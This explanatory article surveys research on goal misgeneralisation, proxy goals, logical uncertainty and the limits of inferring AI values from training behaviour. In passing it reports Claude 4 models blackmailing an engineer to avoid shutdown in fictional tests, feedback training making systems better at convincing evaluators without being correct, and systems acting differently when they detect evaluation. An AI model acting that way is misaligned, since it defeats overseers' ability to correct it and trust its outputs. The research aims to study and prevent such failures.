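# How learned values hold up in unprecedented situations: logical uncertainty and generalisation beyond training

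## What it means for learned values to hold in a new situation

An AI system acquires most of its goals and preferences through training, which covers only some of the situations the system will later meet. In a new situation, its values may favour something its designers never wanted, even though they matched the designers' wishes in every case anyone had checked. The system may also be unable to work out what its options would lead to even if it knows all the relevant facts and rules, a problem researchers call logical uncertainty.

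*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an example of learned values going wrong. An agent in a simulated 3D world gains reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and loses reward for each wrong visit. The order changes at random between episodes, so the agent cannot memorise it, but in training an expert bot often walked the correct route. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route after the bot disappeared, and it usually got the order right first time. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway. It kept losing reward and did far worse than it would have by moving at random, even though it could see its past rewards throughout. Training included no reward for following, though it did include a side task of predicting where the bot was.

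The designers' *intended goal*, what they wanted the system to pursue, was a correct tour of the spheres. Following the partner was a *proxy goal*, a different goal that calls for the same behaviour in most or all training cases. The anti-expert created a *distinguishing case*, a situation in which the two goals call for different behaviour. *Learned values* are whatever a system has come to pursue or prefer through training, whether someone can read them off as a formula or has to infer them from its behaviour.

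### Where learned values come from

The sphere agent learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program gives the system a numerical reward after its actions and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The trained system does not have to contain a copy of the reward rule, and the sphere agent evidently did not act on one.

Nobody can write a scoring rule for most of what people want from a language model, so developers collect human ratings. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. What earns a good rating may differ from what the raters wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making more of the answers correct. The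 essay *What Values May an AI Learn?* explains how this could happen in a simplified design where one component, the critic, learns to predict ratings. The critic can predict ratings fairly well by favouring text that matches the system's own beliefs. Favouring text that matches the *user's* beliefs is about as easy to learn and predicts ratings better, because users also mark down true statements they think are false. The essay adds that current language models have no separate critic and are first trained on human writing, which probably helps make them mostly nice.

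A designer could also label outcomes as good or bad and let the system learn to classify the rest. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a training set that labels happy humans "good" and needlessly suffering humans "bad". The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good. A system that learned this rule might build animatronic figures.

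Developers of today's language models write down a target, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and train towards it with a combination of ratings, example conversations and documents that discuss the target. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) follow the psychologist Milton Rokeach in defining values as standards that guide action, and cite his remark that values show most clearly under challenge. The remark applies here because a system's behaviour gives little evidence of whether it has the intended goal or a proxy when the two agree. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, by affordability for one model and by American culture for the other, then gave both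 identical training on those preferences. The first model went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. Two formal papers address the same problem more generally. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a proof about goals that coincide throughout training and diverge elsewhere, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) coins "saferous" for conduct that is safe only while some condition of training lasts.

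### Values written in and values attributed

The phrase "a system's values" can mean two different things. *What is ambitious value learning?* considers an AI with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The function may be learned from data or written by a designer, but it has to be an explicit part of the AI, which then maximises it. An engineer could in principle inspect such a system and find the function.

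An ordinary neural network has no labelled component that holds its goal, so people attribute a goal to it based on its behaviour. Shah and colleagues count a network's behaviour in a given setting as consistent with a goal if the network performs the corresponding task well there. The network doesn't have to represent the goal internally or desire it. Several goals may fit the same behaviour, and because the test applies to one setting at a time, a goal that fits in training may not fit elsewhere.

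Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide some evidence that talk of learned values is more than a manner of speaking. They trained 108 small agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, one goal object at a time, then tested them with pairs of objects, including colours and shapes no agent had encountered. For each agent they fitted one score per object, so that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores fitted on some pairs predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the held-out pairs, although training had not required such orderly preferences. The agents are tiny and the choices trivial, and the result leaves open whether anything inside the network corresponds to a score. Still, a short list of attributed preferences predicted behaviour in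 unfamiliar mazes, which is most of what we need from the term "values" here.

### Lacking the ability, or competently pursuing the wrong thing

The *training distribution* is the range of situations a system met in training, together with how often each occurred. A situation is *out of distribution* if training did not cover it, or covered it so rarely that it had little influence. An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows why frequency matters. They trained another agent, in episodes of only 25 steps, to collect apples while monsters chased it and to use shields for protection. Monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was useful. In longer episodes the agent destroyed the monsters, then kept collecting useless shields when it could have been collecting apples. Training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields, so it had the information it needed to tell them apart,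 but too little pressure to use it.

Much of what stays fixed during training never occurs to anyone as a condition. Shah and colleagues give the examples of there being no major world war and of clean water being cheap in rich countries. For current systems, the difference between training and use can be more ordinary. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the harmlessness training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chat without software tools. That training was enough for chat, but in fictional tests where the model acted on its own with tools, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers now attribute this mainly to the training not covering such situations.

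A system can fail out of distribution because it lacks the ability to cope with the new situation. This happened when Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map. With the anti-expert, the agent still avoided obstacles as well as before, but it pursued the wrong goal. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system that behaved as intended in training competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. It can do far more harm than incompetence. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored around 0 or 1, whereas this one got a large negative score.

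Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn the distinction into a calculation. Take a recorded path $\tau$ through the new environment and compare two explanations of it. One supposes that the system pursues some reward function $R$, and averages over the candidates:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

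Here $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is the weight given to each candidate reward in advance. Under the rival explanation, the system is a "device", a fixed way of behaving with no goal behind it, and averaging over devices in the same way gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. If the system earns little reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average, it has misgeneralised its goal. Whether a system meets this test depends on which rewards and devices one lists and how one weights them. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. If it isn't, they call the result an ability failure.

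Both kinds of failure differ from *misspecification*, where the designers reward the wrong thing. In practice they can be hard to tell apart. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a proxy goal of being informative from innocuous questions. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so their feedback may have favoured such answers.

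### Three senses of "stable"

An AI's values can be stable in three senses. *Constancy* means that the system ranks new outcomes by the same rule it used for old ones. *Agreement* means that its judgments still match those humans would make. *Persistence* means that its values survive further learning.

A learned rule can stay the same in a new situation and no longer match what people want. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before COVID-19 to arrange Alice's social life. Because Alice always met friends in restaurants, it learned to book restaurants, when it should have learned to book whatever she prefers. When Alice asks for a video call during the pandemic, the assistant, still following its rule, urges her to go to her usual restaurant for the curry and falsely assures her that vaccinated people cannot catch the virus. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that the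 use of a system can itself create situations that the system's values do not fit. Once millions of people write with AI, whether a person or a machine wrote a text becomes an ethical question that did not exist when developers fixed the system's notion of honesty.

An agent's values can also persist when its designers don't want them to. Brown and Young trained most of their maze agents in two stages, with a new goal object in the second. Afterwards, these agents still valued features of the first object, even those irrelevant to the new task.

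The reverse happened when Shah and colleagues let an agent learn continuously while it chopped trees for reward in a simulated forest. The trees grew back faster when more were standing. The agent first learned to chop as fast as it could and stripped most of its environments bare. After a long period of almost no reward, it learned to stop chopping when six or fewer trees remained. Its values came to match what its designers intended only because its earlier values did not persist.

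Constancy and persistence are also distinct. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that training language models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A model might apply its values with perfect constancy until that extra training, then lose some of them through it. Constancy can also fail without further training. In one test by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

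Agreement is the property people ultimately want, and the other two are worth having only where it already holds, since otherwise they preserve a mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues therefore ask both whether rewarding good behaviour in realistic domains makes a model behave well outside them and whether the improvement lasts.

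### Why the world does not correct a value

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect attempts at aligning very capable AI to fail, contrasts beliefs with values. A system with a wrong belief makes predictions that fail, and training can use those failures to correct the belief. A system whose values fit the test cases but diverge outside them can predict the world perfectly and still pursue the wrong thing. The sphere agent could see the negative rewards, which would have given an agent that cared about reward a reason to stop, but gave no such reason to an agent that follows its partner. Greater intelligence does not obviously help. Soares and Fallenstein point out that people have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they have not turned against contraceptives.

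The contrast is not absolute, because people can watch a system, object to what it does and retrain it, so that an observation leads to a corrected value. But this correction comes from people and covers only the situations they see and judge. It also relies on imperfect tools. When Kutasov and colleagues used their model of human preferences to select training examples for the blackmail-type tests, it did worse than a simpler filter, probably because it hadn't learned proper conduct in that setting well either. MIRI goes on to conclude that abilities will carry over to new situations better than values do. The main evidence is a single case, human evolution, and the contrast alone does not show how often values go wrong.

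For some outcomes, there is no record of human attitudes that could be used to correct a machine's estimate of human values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the *value generalization problem*. Let $V$ be the function that gives each outcome the value a person would put on it if they encountered it. The person's behaviour can reveal $V$ only on some subset $S$ of outcomes. A machine's estimate $V'$ may match $V$ everywhere on $S$ and be wrong anywhere else. For example, most people would strongly dislike finding a scorpion in their bedroom, but have never had occasion to show this by fleeing one.

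This problem differs from the older one of interpreting behaviour. If Ben takes a can of anchovies off the shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label, and background knowledge about him can help to decide which. But no interpretation of Ben's behaviour covers outcomes he has never responded to, which necessarily include new technologies and new kinds of catastrophe. Statistics about other people can predict which songs someone will like, but there are no statistics for an outcome without precedent. The problem also grows with a system's ability, because a system that can bring about more outcomes needs correct values for more of them.

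De Font-Reaulx thinks it is solvable, since people value many things for the sake of others. The value of an outcome is then its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus the difference it makes to everything else the person cares about:

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

Suppose a person values catching flu at −100 and staying well at 0, and a vaccine cuts the risk of flu from 20% to 5%. Vaccination then has an instrumental value of 15, and a machine could work that out without watching the person get a shot. In the same way, it could infer that people would hate an unprecedented catastrophe. This seems right for outcomes that clearly damage things everybody wants. It helps less when a new situation makes basic values conflict in a way nobody has faced before. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do when a person's wish rests on a false belief, as with a smoker who thinks smoking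 is harmless.

$V$ may also not be settled. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* objects that different life experiences would give the same person different values, so no set of experiments could recover one complete function. The post's author suggests starting from the person as they are now, but concedes that if the objection holds in general, any scheme that needs a true human utility function is doomed.

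### Not knowing what follows

The formula for $V(o)$ assumes that someone can work out what $o$ leads to. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing an elaborate machine that sends a ball from one input chute to one of two output chutes. A reasoner who does not know which machine is in the box has *empirical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about how the world is. A reasoner who has the full blueprint may still be unable to tell where the ball will come out, because the machine is too complicated to trace. This is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts, rules or programs one already has. Standard probability theory cannot represent it because the theory assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Real reasoners face logical uncertainty whenever they think through a plan or ask what a piece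 of software will do.

In a new situation, an AI system often has to estimate consequences it cannot compute and apply its values to a choice its training didn't cover. Suppose a system advises a government on an unfamiliar disease and has a complete program that simulates its spread. It knows every line of the program but cannot run it for every policy before the decision is due, so it has to guess at the output, perhaps with rules of thumb that worked for earlier diseases. Nobody has told it how many years of closed borders would be justified to save a given number of lives, because nobody has faced that choice. In familiar cases, feedback had tuned its estimates and its values together. In this case neither has been tested, and if the advice turns out badly, an observer may not be able to tell whether the system had the wrong values or miscalculated.

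## Why agreement in familiar cases leaves new cases open

While the sphere agent followed its partner round the correct route, its training scores could not reveal which goal it had. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues turn this kind of observation into a proof. It rests on four premises:

1. Training covers only some of the situations that can arise.
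2. In all of those, some proxy goal has exactly the same best behaviour as the intended goal.
3. In some other situation, pursuing the proxy goes badly by the standard of the intended goal.
4. The training method may produce any system that does as well as possible in training.

Training may therefore produce a system with the proxy goal, which will then fail in the new situation. The first three premises are easy to grant for most of what people want from AI, but the fourth is more open to dispute.

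The paper applies the argument to *eliciting latent knowledge*, a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. The task is to train a capable AI to report honestly what it believes, even about facts its developers cannot observe. Because the developers cannot see these "latent" facts, they cannot reward an answer for matching them.

### The argument in exact terms

Friedl and colleagues describe an agent's situation with a *causal influence diagram*. Circles stand for facts about the world, a square for the agent's decision, and a diamond for the score that training tries to raise. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow from a fact to the square means the agent sees that fact before it decides. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects the readings, but nobody measures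 it, so no arrow runs from sunshine to the AI's decision or to its score.

A new situation is a change in how some of these facts come about, while the rest of the diagram stays the same. Reports may start to come from a hotter country, or the wind gauge may jam and always read zero. In this framework, an agent is a rule that assigns a policy (a way of choosing answers) to every such change. It is *robustly capable* if the policy it assigns is always the best one for that change. A robustly capable weather agent that learned the gauge had jammed would stop repeating "no wind" and estimate the wind from the other readings.

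Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of situations available for training, $U$ the training score, and $\tilde U$ some other score. Training has *goal-environment ambiguity* between $U$ and $\tilde U$ if the two have the same set of best policies in every situation in $\mathcal{S}$. The second score *substantially diverges* from the first if, in at least one situation, every policy $\pi$ that maximises $\tilde U$ does far worse on $U$ than the best policy $\pi^*$ would:

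$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]\ll\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U]$$

An agent *misgeneralises its goal* if it is optimal for $U$ throughout training, but in new situations is optimal for some $\tilde U$ and does very badly on $U$. The definition requires every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ in those situations to do very badly on $U$, because an agent might otherwise happen to choose one that was good on both. It doesn't specify a threshold for "very badly".

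This definition is stricter than the one Shah and colleagues gave in 2022, which counted a system as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would make it good at it. The sphere agent was not optimal at anything, so real cases fit the newer definition only approximately.

The central lemma has a short proof, which starts with an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ perfectly in every situation. In training, its policies are the best ones for $\tilde U$ and, because of the ambiguity, also for $U$, so it gets the highest possible score. Because of the divergence, it does very badly on $U$ in some situation outside training. A training method that may output any agent with the highest possible score may therefore output this one.

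The proof does not require the agent to be confused or deceptive, and it does not depend on the size of the training set. More examples from the same situations would not help, because the agent would get those right too.

### Two ways to check code

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the lemma with an AI that learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Suppose the training set has 1,000 snippets (an invented number) and the engineer labels every one correctly. The AI could learn to say what is correct or to say what the engineer would say, and either policy would match all 1,000 labels.

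If somebody carefully hides faults in 100 snippets and 70 of the snippets fool the engineer, the two policies give opposite answers on those 70 and agree on the other 30.

| Policy | Training score (of 1,000) | Right answers on deceptive snippets (of 100) | Answers the engineer would accept (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what is correct | 1,000 | 100 | 30 |
| Say what the engineer would say | 1,000 | 30 | 100 |

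As the last column shows, if the developers noticed the problem and asked the engineer to label the deceptive snippets for further training, they would reward the wrong policy. Another million ordinary snippets would add a million to both policies' scores. Correct labels for some deceptive snippets, perhaps from the people who hid the faults, would separate these two policies, but a third policy, "say what the engineer and the fault-hiders would say between them", would still fit all the data.

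### Feedback with and without mistakes

An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that says whatever its evaluator would say. Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about when training produces one.

The theorem on flawed feedback concerns *learnable mistakes*, which occur when the agent's best guess at the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess at the truth. If training contains such mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because the best policy has to match the evaluator's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. If the engineer always overlooks a certain kind of memory error, then calling such code correct scores higher than calling it faulty. Random slips are less harmful. If an engineer mislabels one snippet in fifty for no discernible reason, the truth is still the best predictor of the verdict. This theorem is about misspecification, since the unwanted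 behaviour already scores higher in training.

With perfect feedback, failure is no longer guaranteed, but it remains possible. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The goals "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator believes" then have the same best policies throughout training, but different ones wherever the evaluator would err. The lemma applies, so a training method that may produce any robustly capable agent may produce an evaluation simulator. Within the theorem, the only way to avoid this is to have an evaluator who would never be wrong in any situation, and no such evaluator exists for questions too hard for people.

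Honest answers can be false. A football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, and so ignores their accurate reports, makes honest calls that are false. But Friedl and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the honest answers of a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent are exactly the true ones. For such an agent, rewarding truth would be a good way to reward honesty if the developers could recognise the truth everywhere, so the trouble does not come only from rewarding truth when the aim was honesty. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a related theorem: if a system can detect that it is under evaluation, no finite set of behavioural tests can single out its true policy.

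### Does training favour the intended goal?

The proofs assume that training is *indifferent* between equally capable agents. The paper defines a method as indifferent between two agents if it may output either one "for all the developers know". So the premise is partly about the developers' ignorance, and so is the conclusion. A method could produce the honest agent 999 times in 1,000 and still count as indifferent if the developers could not rule out the other outcome. The theorem shows that the developers cannot be certain of success, but not how likely they are to fail.

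There is good evidence that training strongly favours some of the rules that fit its data over others. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that learn a rule assigning 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. They trained the networks on 64 strings and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ rules fit the training half perfectly and differ on the test half. A learner that picks among these at random does no better than chance on the test, but ordinary networks did much better when the true rule was simple.

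The reason is a strong preference for simple rules. If $K(f)$ measures the complexity of rule $f$, by how poorly its list of outputs compresses, the chance that a network with random weights expresses $f$ is at most roughly

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The number of rules with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$, so complex rules vastly outnumber simple ones, but in a typical network the preference for simplicity just about cancels their advantage in numbers. When the researchers weakened the preference by starting from more widely spread weights, the networks got worse at learning simple rules.

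This shows that training does not pick evenly among all the solutions that fit. If it did, neural networks would not work at all. It does not guarantee that training finds the intended goal, though, because the lemma needs only one badly behaved agent among the possible outputs, and a preference for simplicity can make that agent *more* likely. In the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, the standard network most often learned a rule simpler than the true one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* makes the same point about hard problems such as vision, where a simple solution probably relies on superficial features that will fail elsewhere. It proposes training a small network first. If the small network can solve the task, the data probably contain a shortcut.

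It is unclear which code-checking policy would be simpler for a network. Imitating the engineer seems to require a model of code plus a model of the engineer's blind spots. But a language model trained on human writing already has much information about what people tend to believe, and "looks fine to a competent reader" may be easier to detect than correctness.

When several solutions fit the same data, training measurably favours some over others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer often become malicious on unrelated subjects. The models could learn the narrow task alone, but the general solution was more stable and more efficient. To get the narrow solution, the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other domains, as described in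 an earlier update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. The resulting models gave bad medical advice and answered other questions normally. Developers can therefore sometimes change what training favours, but they first have to know what it favours, and experts surveyed in advance failed to predict that the misbehaviour would spread.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists several such preferences and finds that they favour different motivations. In its example, an AI that gets the highest possible reward in training might want reward itself, might want long-term power and collect reward as a way to get deployed, or might have a patchwork of narrow drives that together happen to earn the highest reward. Simplicity may favour a single goal that works everywhere, while speed may favour the patchwork, which needs less reasoning. A counting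 argument favours power-seeking, because a huge variety of long-term goals would lead to it.

The choice matters a great deal in unfamiliar situations. The follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, observes that a more capable reward-seeker would have reason to try creative new ways to get reward, whereas a patchwork tuned to the training tasks probably would not pursue unprecedented strategies competently.

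The counting argument looks like the weakest of these. A commenter on the original post objects that such arguments are not valid without some account of which solutions neural networks tend to find. The seven-bit experiments support this objection, because anyone who had only counted the rules that fit would have expected the networks never to generalise.

The post also gives a reason to doubt that models reach the maximum reward in training. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying certain ways of cheating that would have earned more reward, and so stay closer to what they learned from human text. The premise of a perfectly capable agent is false for such models, which could be good or bad depending on what they learned from that text.

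The lemma still implies that a perfect training record cannot by itself show that a system has the intended goal. The probability that it has the wrong goal depends on facts about the particular training method, which experimenters have to find out case by case.

### How much behaviour can rule out

Developers might accept some uncertainty about a system's goals if its past behaviour at least let them rule out the worst choices in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out when this is possible. They assume that an agent has an internal model of the world and picks whatever maximises its expected utility according to that model. An observer sees the agent's decisions, their results and the utility it receives. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are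 accurate in the training environment.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe. In training, two types have blood pressure at a certain level and the other three do not. The AI knows exactly how well each treatment works in this population. The developers then want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at that level.

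Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that match every observation from training but would lead an AI to choose different treatments for the new patients. In the first model, A helps 20% of these patients and B helps 80%, so an AI with this model would choose B. In the second, A helps 80% and B helps 40%, so the AI would choose A. The two AIs' past behaviour would be identical, because the models differ only in what would happen to the three types whose blood pressure was never at that level in training.

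The observations do narrow things down a little. Let $\Delta$ be the expected benefit of B minus that of A in the new setting, as the AI sees it. It could in principle be anything from −1 to 1. The lowest value compatible with the training data is

$$\Delta_{\min}=P_B(z,\text{ benefit})+P_A(z,\text{ no benefit})-1$$

where $P_B(z,\text{ benefit})$ is the share of training patients who would both have the blood pressure level $z$ and benefit from treatment B, and the other term is the same for patients who would not benefit from A. In the example this is $0.4+0.2-1=-0.4$. A similar calculation gives a highest value of 0.8. Since the range includes zero, an observer can rule out neither treatment.

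The formula also implies that an observer can infer more from the AI's past behaviour if the new condition was common in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of training patients already had the level $z$, and that B helped all of these while A helped none. The lowest value would then be $0.9+0.9-1=0.8$, and an observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. Observing an agent that is grounded in several environments tightens the limits further.

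Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about certain variables will change, but not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision. They also prove that behaviour cannot reveal whether an agent regards its own decisions as fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group, because any record of behaviour is compatible with both no gap between the groups and a large one.

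These results take the agent's utility as known. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has learned a proxy for that utility. They find that nothing can be inferred about the agent's choices in new settings without some assumption about how the proxy relates to the observed utility. If the medical AI's own notion of health agrees with the official measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates health, the lowest value of $\Delta$ falls from −0.4 to −0.64. With no assumption, it falls to −1, the same as without any data.

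The two papers thus identify different sources of uncertainty about new cases. The misgeneralising agent in the lemma can have a perfectly accurate picture of the world and still have the wrong goal. The medical AI's goal is known, but the observer cannot tell what it believes about patients unlike those it has treated. An observer of a real system is usually uncertain about both its goal and its beliefs.

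### What the proofs set aside

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so a question always refers to something in the agent's model. They leave open what would count as an honest answer if a question referred to nothing in that model.

They also assume that every agent uses its model of the world as well as possible. They mention that an AI might know more than its questioner simply because it is better at mathematics or logic, or has more computing power, but set this possibility aside. Yet it seems to occur in their own code-checking example. The engineer can read both the snippet and a statement of its purpose, so any doubt about whether the snippet is correct is logical uncertainty. The diagram has to treat correctness as a hidden fact, like unmeasured sunshine, because a reasoner who made perfect use of the text would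 never mislabel a snippet.

A real code checker with exactly the intended goal might also be unable to trace some of the deceptive snippets. If those snippets were the same ones that fooled the engineer, the checker would give the same answers as an evaluation simulator.

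## What experiments with game-playing agents show

Video games suit this case-by-case work because an experimenter can move a single object and see which goal the agent follows. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, rewarding them only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents in levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still ran and jumped well, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

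Small changes to training largely fixed this failure. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents mostly learned to go for it, and more random placement helped further. Shah and colleagues replicated the failure and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere. A maze agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

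The CoinRun failure is also less clear-cut than it first looks. The follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a program that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent also had no single proxy goal. Its network had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave high estimates near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned something like "be at the wall", although both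 were trained with a reward for coins.

### When distinguishing levels are rare

The lemma in the previous section assumes that training contains no distinguishing cases. CoinRun suggests that a few can be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how few are enough, using two theorems and a large set of experiments.

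A level is one possible layout of a game. The return is the total reward from one attempt, with later rewards counting slightly less, on a scale from 0 to 1. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the intended goal.

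Standard reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Any real training run stops a little short of the maximum, so let $\varepsilon$ be the allowed shortfall. Let $\alpha$ be the share of $C$-distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in use, and assume all other levels are non-distinguishing. By Theorem 1, if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best training score, pursues the proxy perfectly in use, and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return there.

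The proof is mostly arithmetic. Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always follows the proxy gets the full return on the other 99%. At worst it gets 0 where it could have had 1 on the remaining 1%, so its average loss is at most

$$0.01\times 1=0.01$$

Training that tolerates an error of 0.01 cannot rule out this policy. If 90% of levels are distinguishing once people use the system, and following the proxy produces a loss of more than 0.8 on each of those levels, the average loss rises above 0.72.

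By the same calculation, a proxy can survive training even when distinguishing levels are more common, provided that following it loses little on each one. If the loss is only 0.2 per distinguishing level, the same training cannot exclude the proxy until more than 5% of levels are distinguishing. Like the earlier lemma, Theorem 1 establishes only that training may produce the wrong policy, so experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

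### Training against the worst levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different objective, based on *regret*. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the gap between the best return anyone could get there and the return the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Imagine an adversary that sees the policy and picks the mix of levels $\Lambda$ on which its average regret is highest. *Minimax expected regret* training looks for the policy that does best against this adversary:

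$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

By Theorem 2, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in use, whatever mix of levels it meets. This is because a policy that can see which level it is in could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix. In the example above, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, and the proxy-following policy would have a regret of over 0.8, eighty times the tolerance.

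An adversary that looked for low scores instead of high regret would choose levels that nobody can solve, such as a maze with the cheese walled in. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, about 80% of the adversary's levels were unsolvable for most training mixes, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary ones. Looking for high regret steers the adversary away from unsolvable levels, which have zero regret because no policy could have done better.

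### Three grid worlds

The experiments used three small maze games, adapted from those of Langosco and colleagues. In two, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese. In the third, it collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only the chests bring reward. When chests are plentiful and keys scarce, collecting every key is a good rule. In the original version, agents that followed this rule went out of their way to gather keys they could never use, and sometimes tried to reach the keys in their inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

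The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also trained some agents without any of these levels and others only on them. The last column of the table gives the share at which ordinary training, on levels drawn at random from a fixed mix, began to produce the intended behaviour.

| Game | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Proxy goal | Share needed |
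|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on the usual levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in levels that distinguished it from the intended goal. They had therefore kept their skills but misgeneralised their goal.

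Because an adversary cannot in practice search every possible mix of levels, the regret-based methods kept a store of about 4,000 levels on which the agent's estimated regret was highest, and trained the agent on those. One method, prioritised level replay, could only store levels that had come up at random. Another, ACCEL, also made small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variants of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

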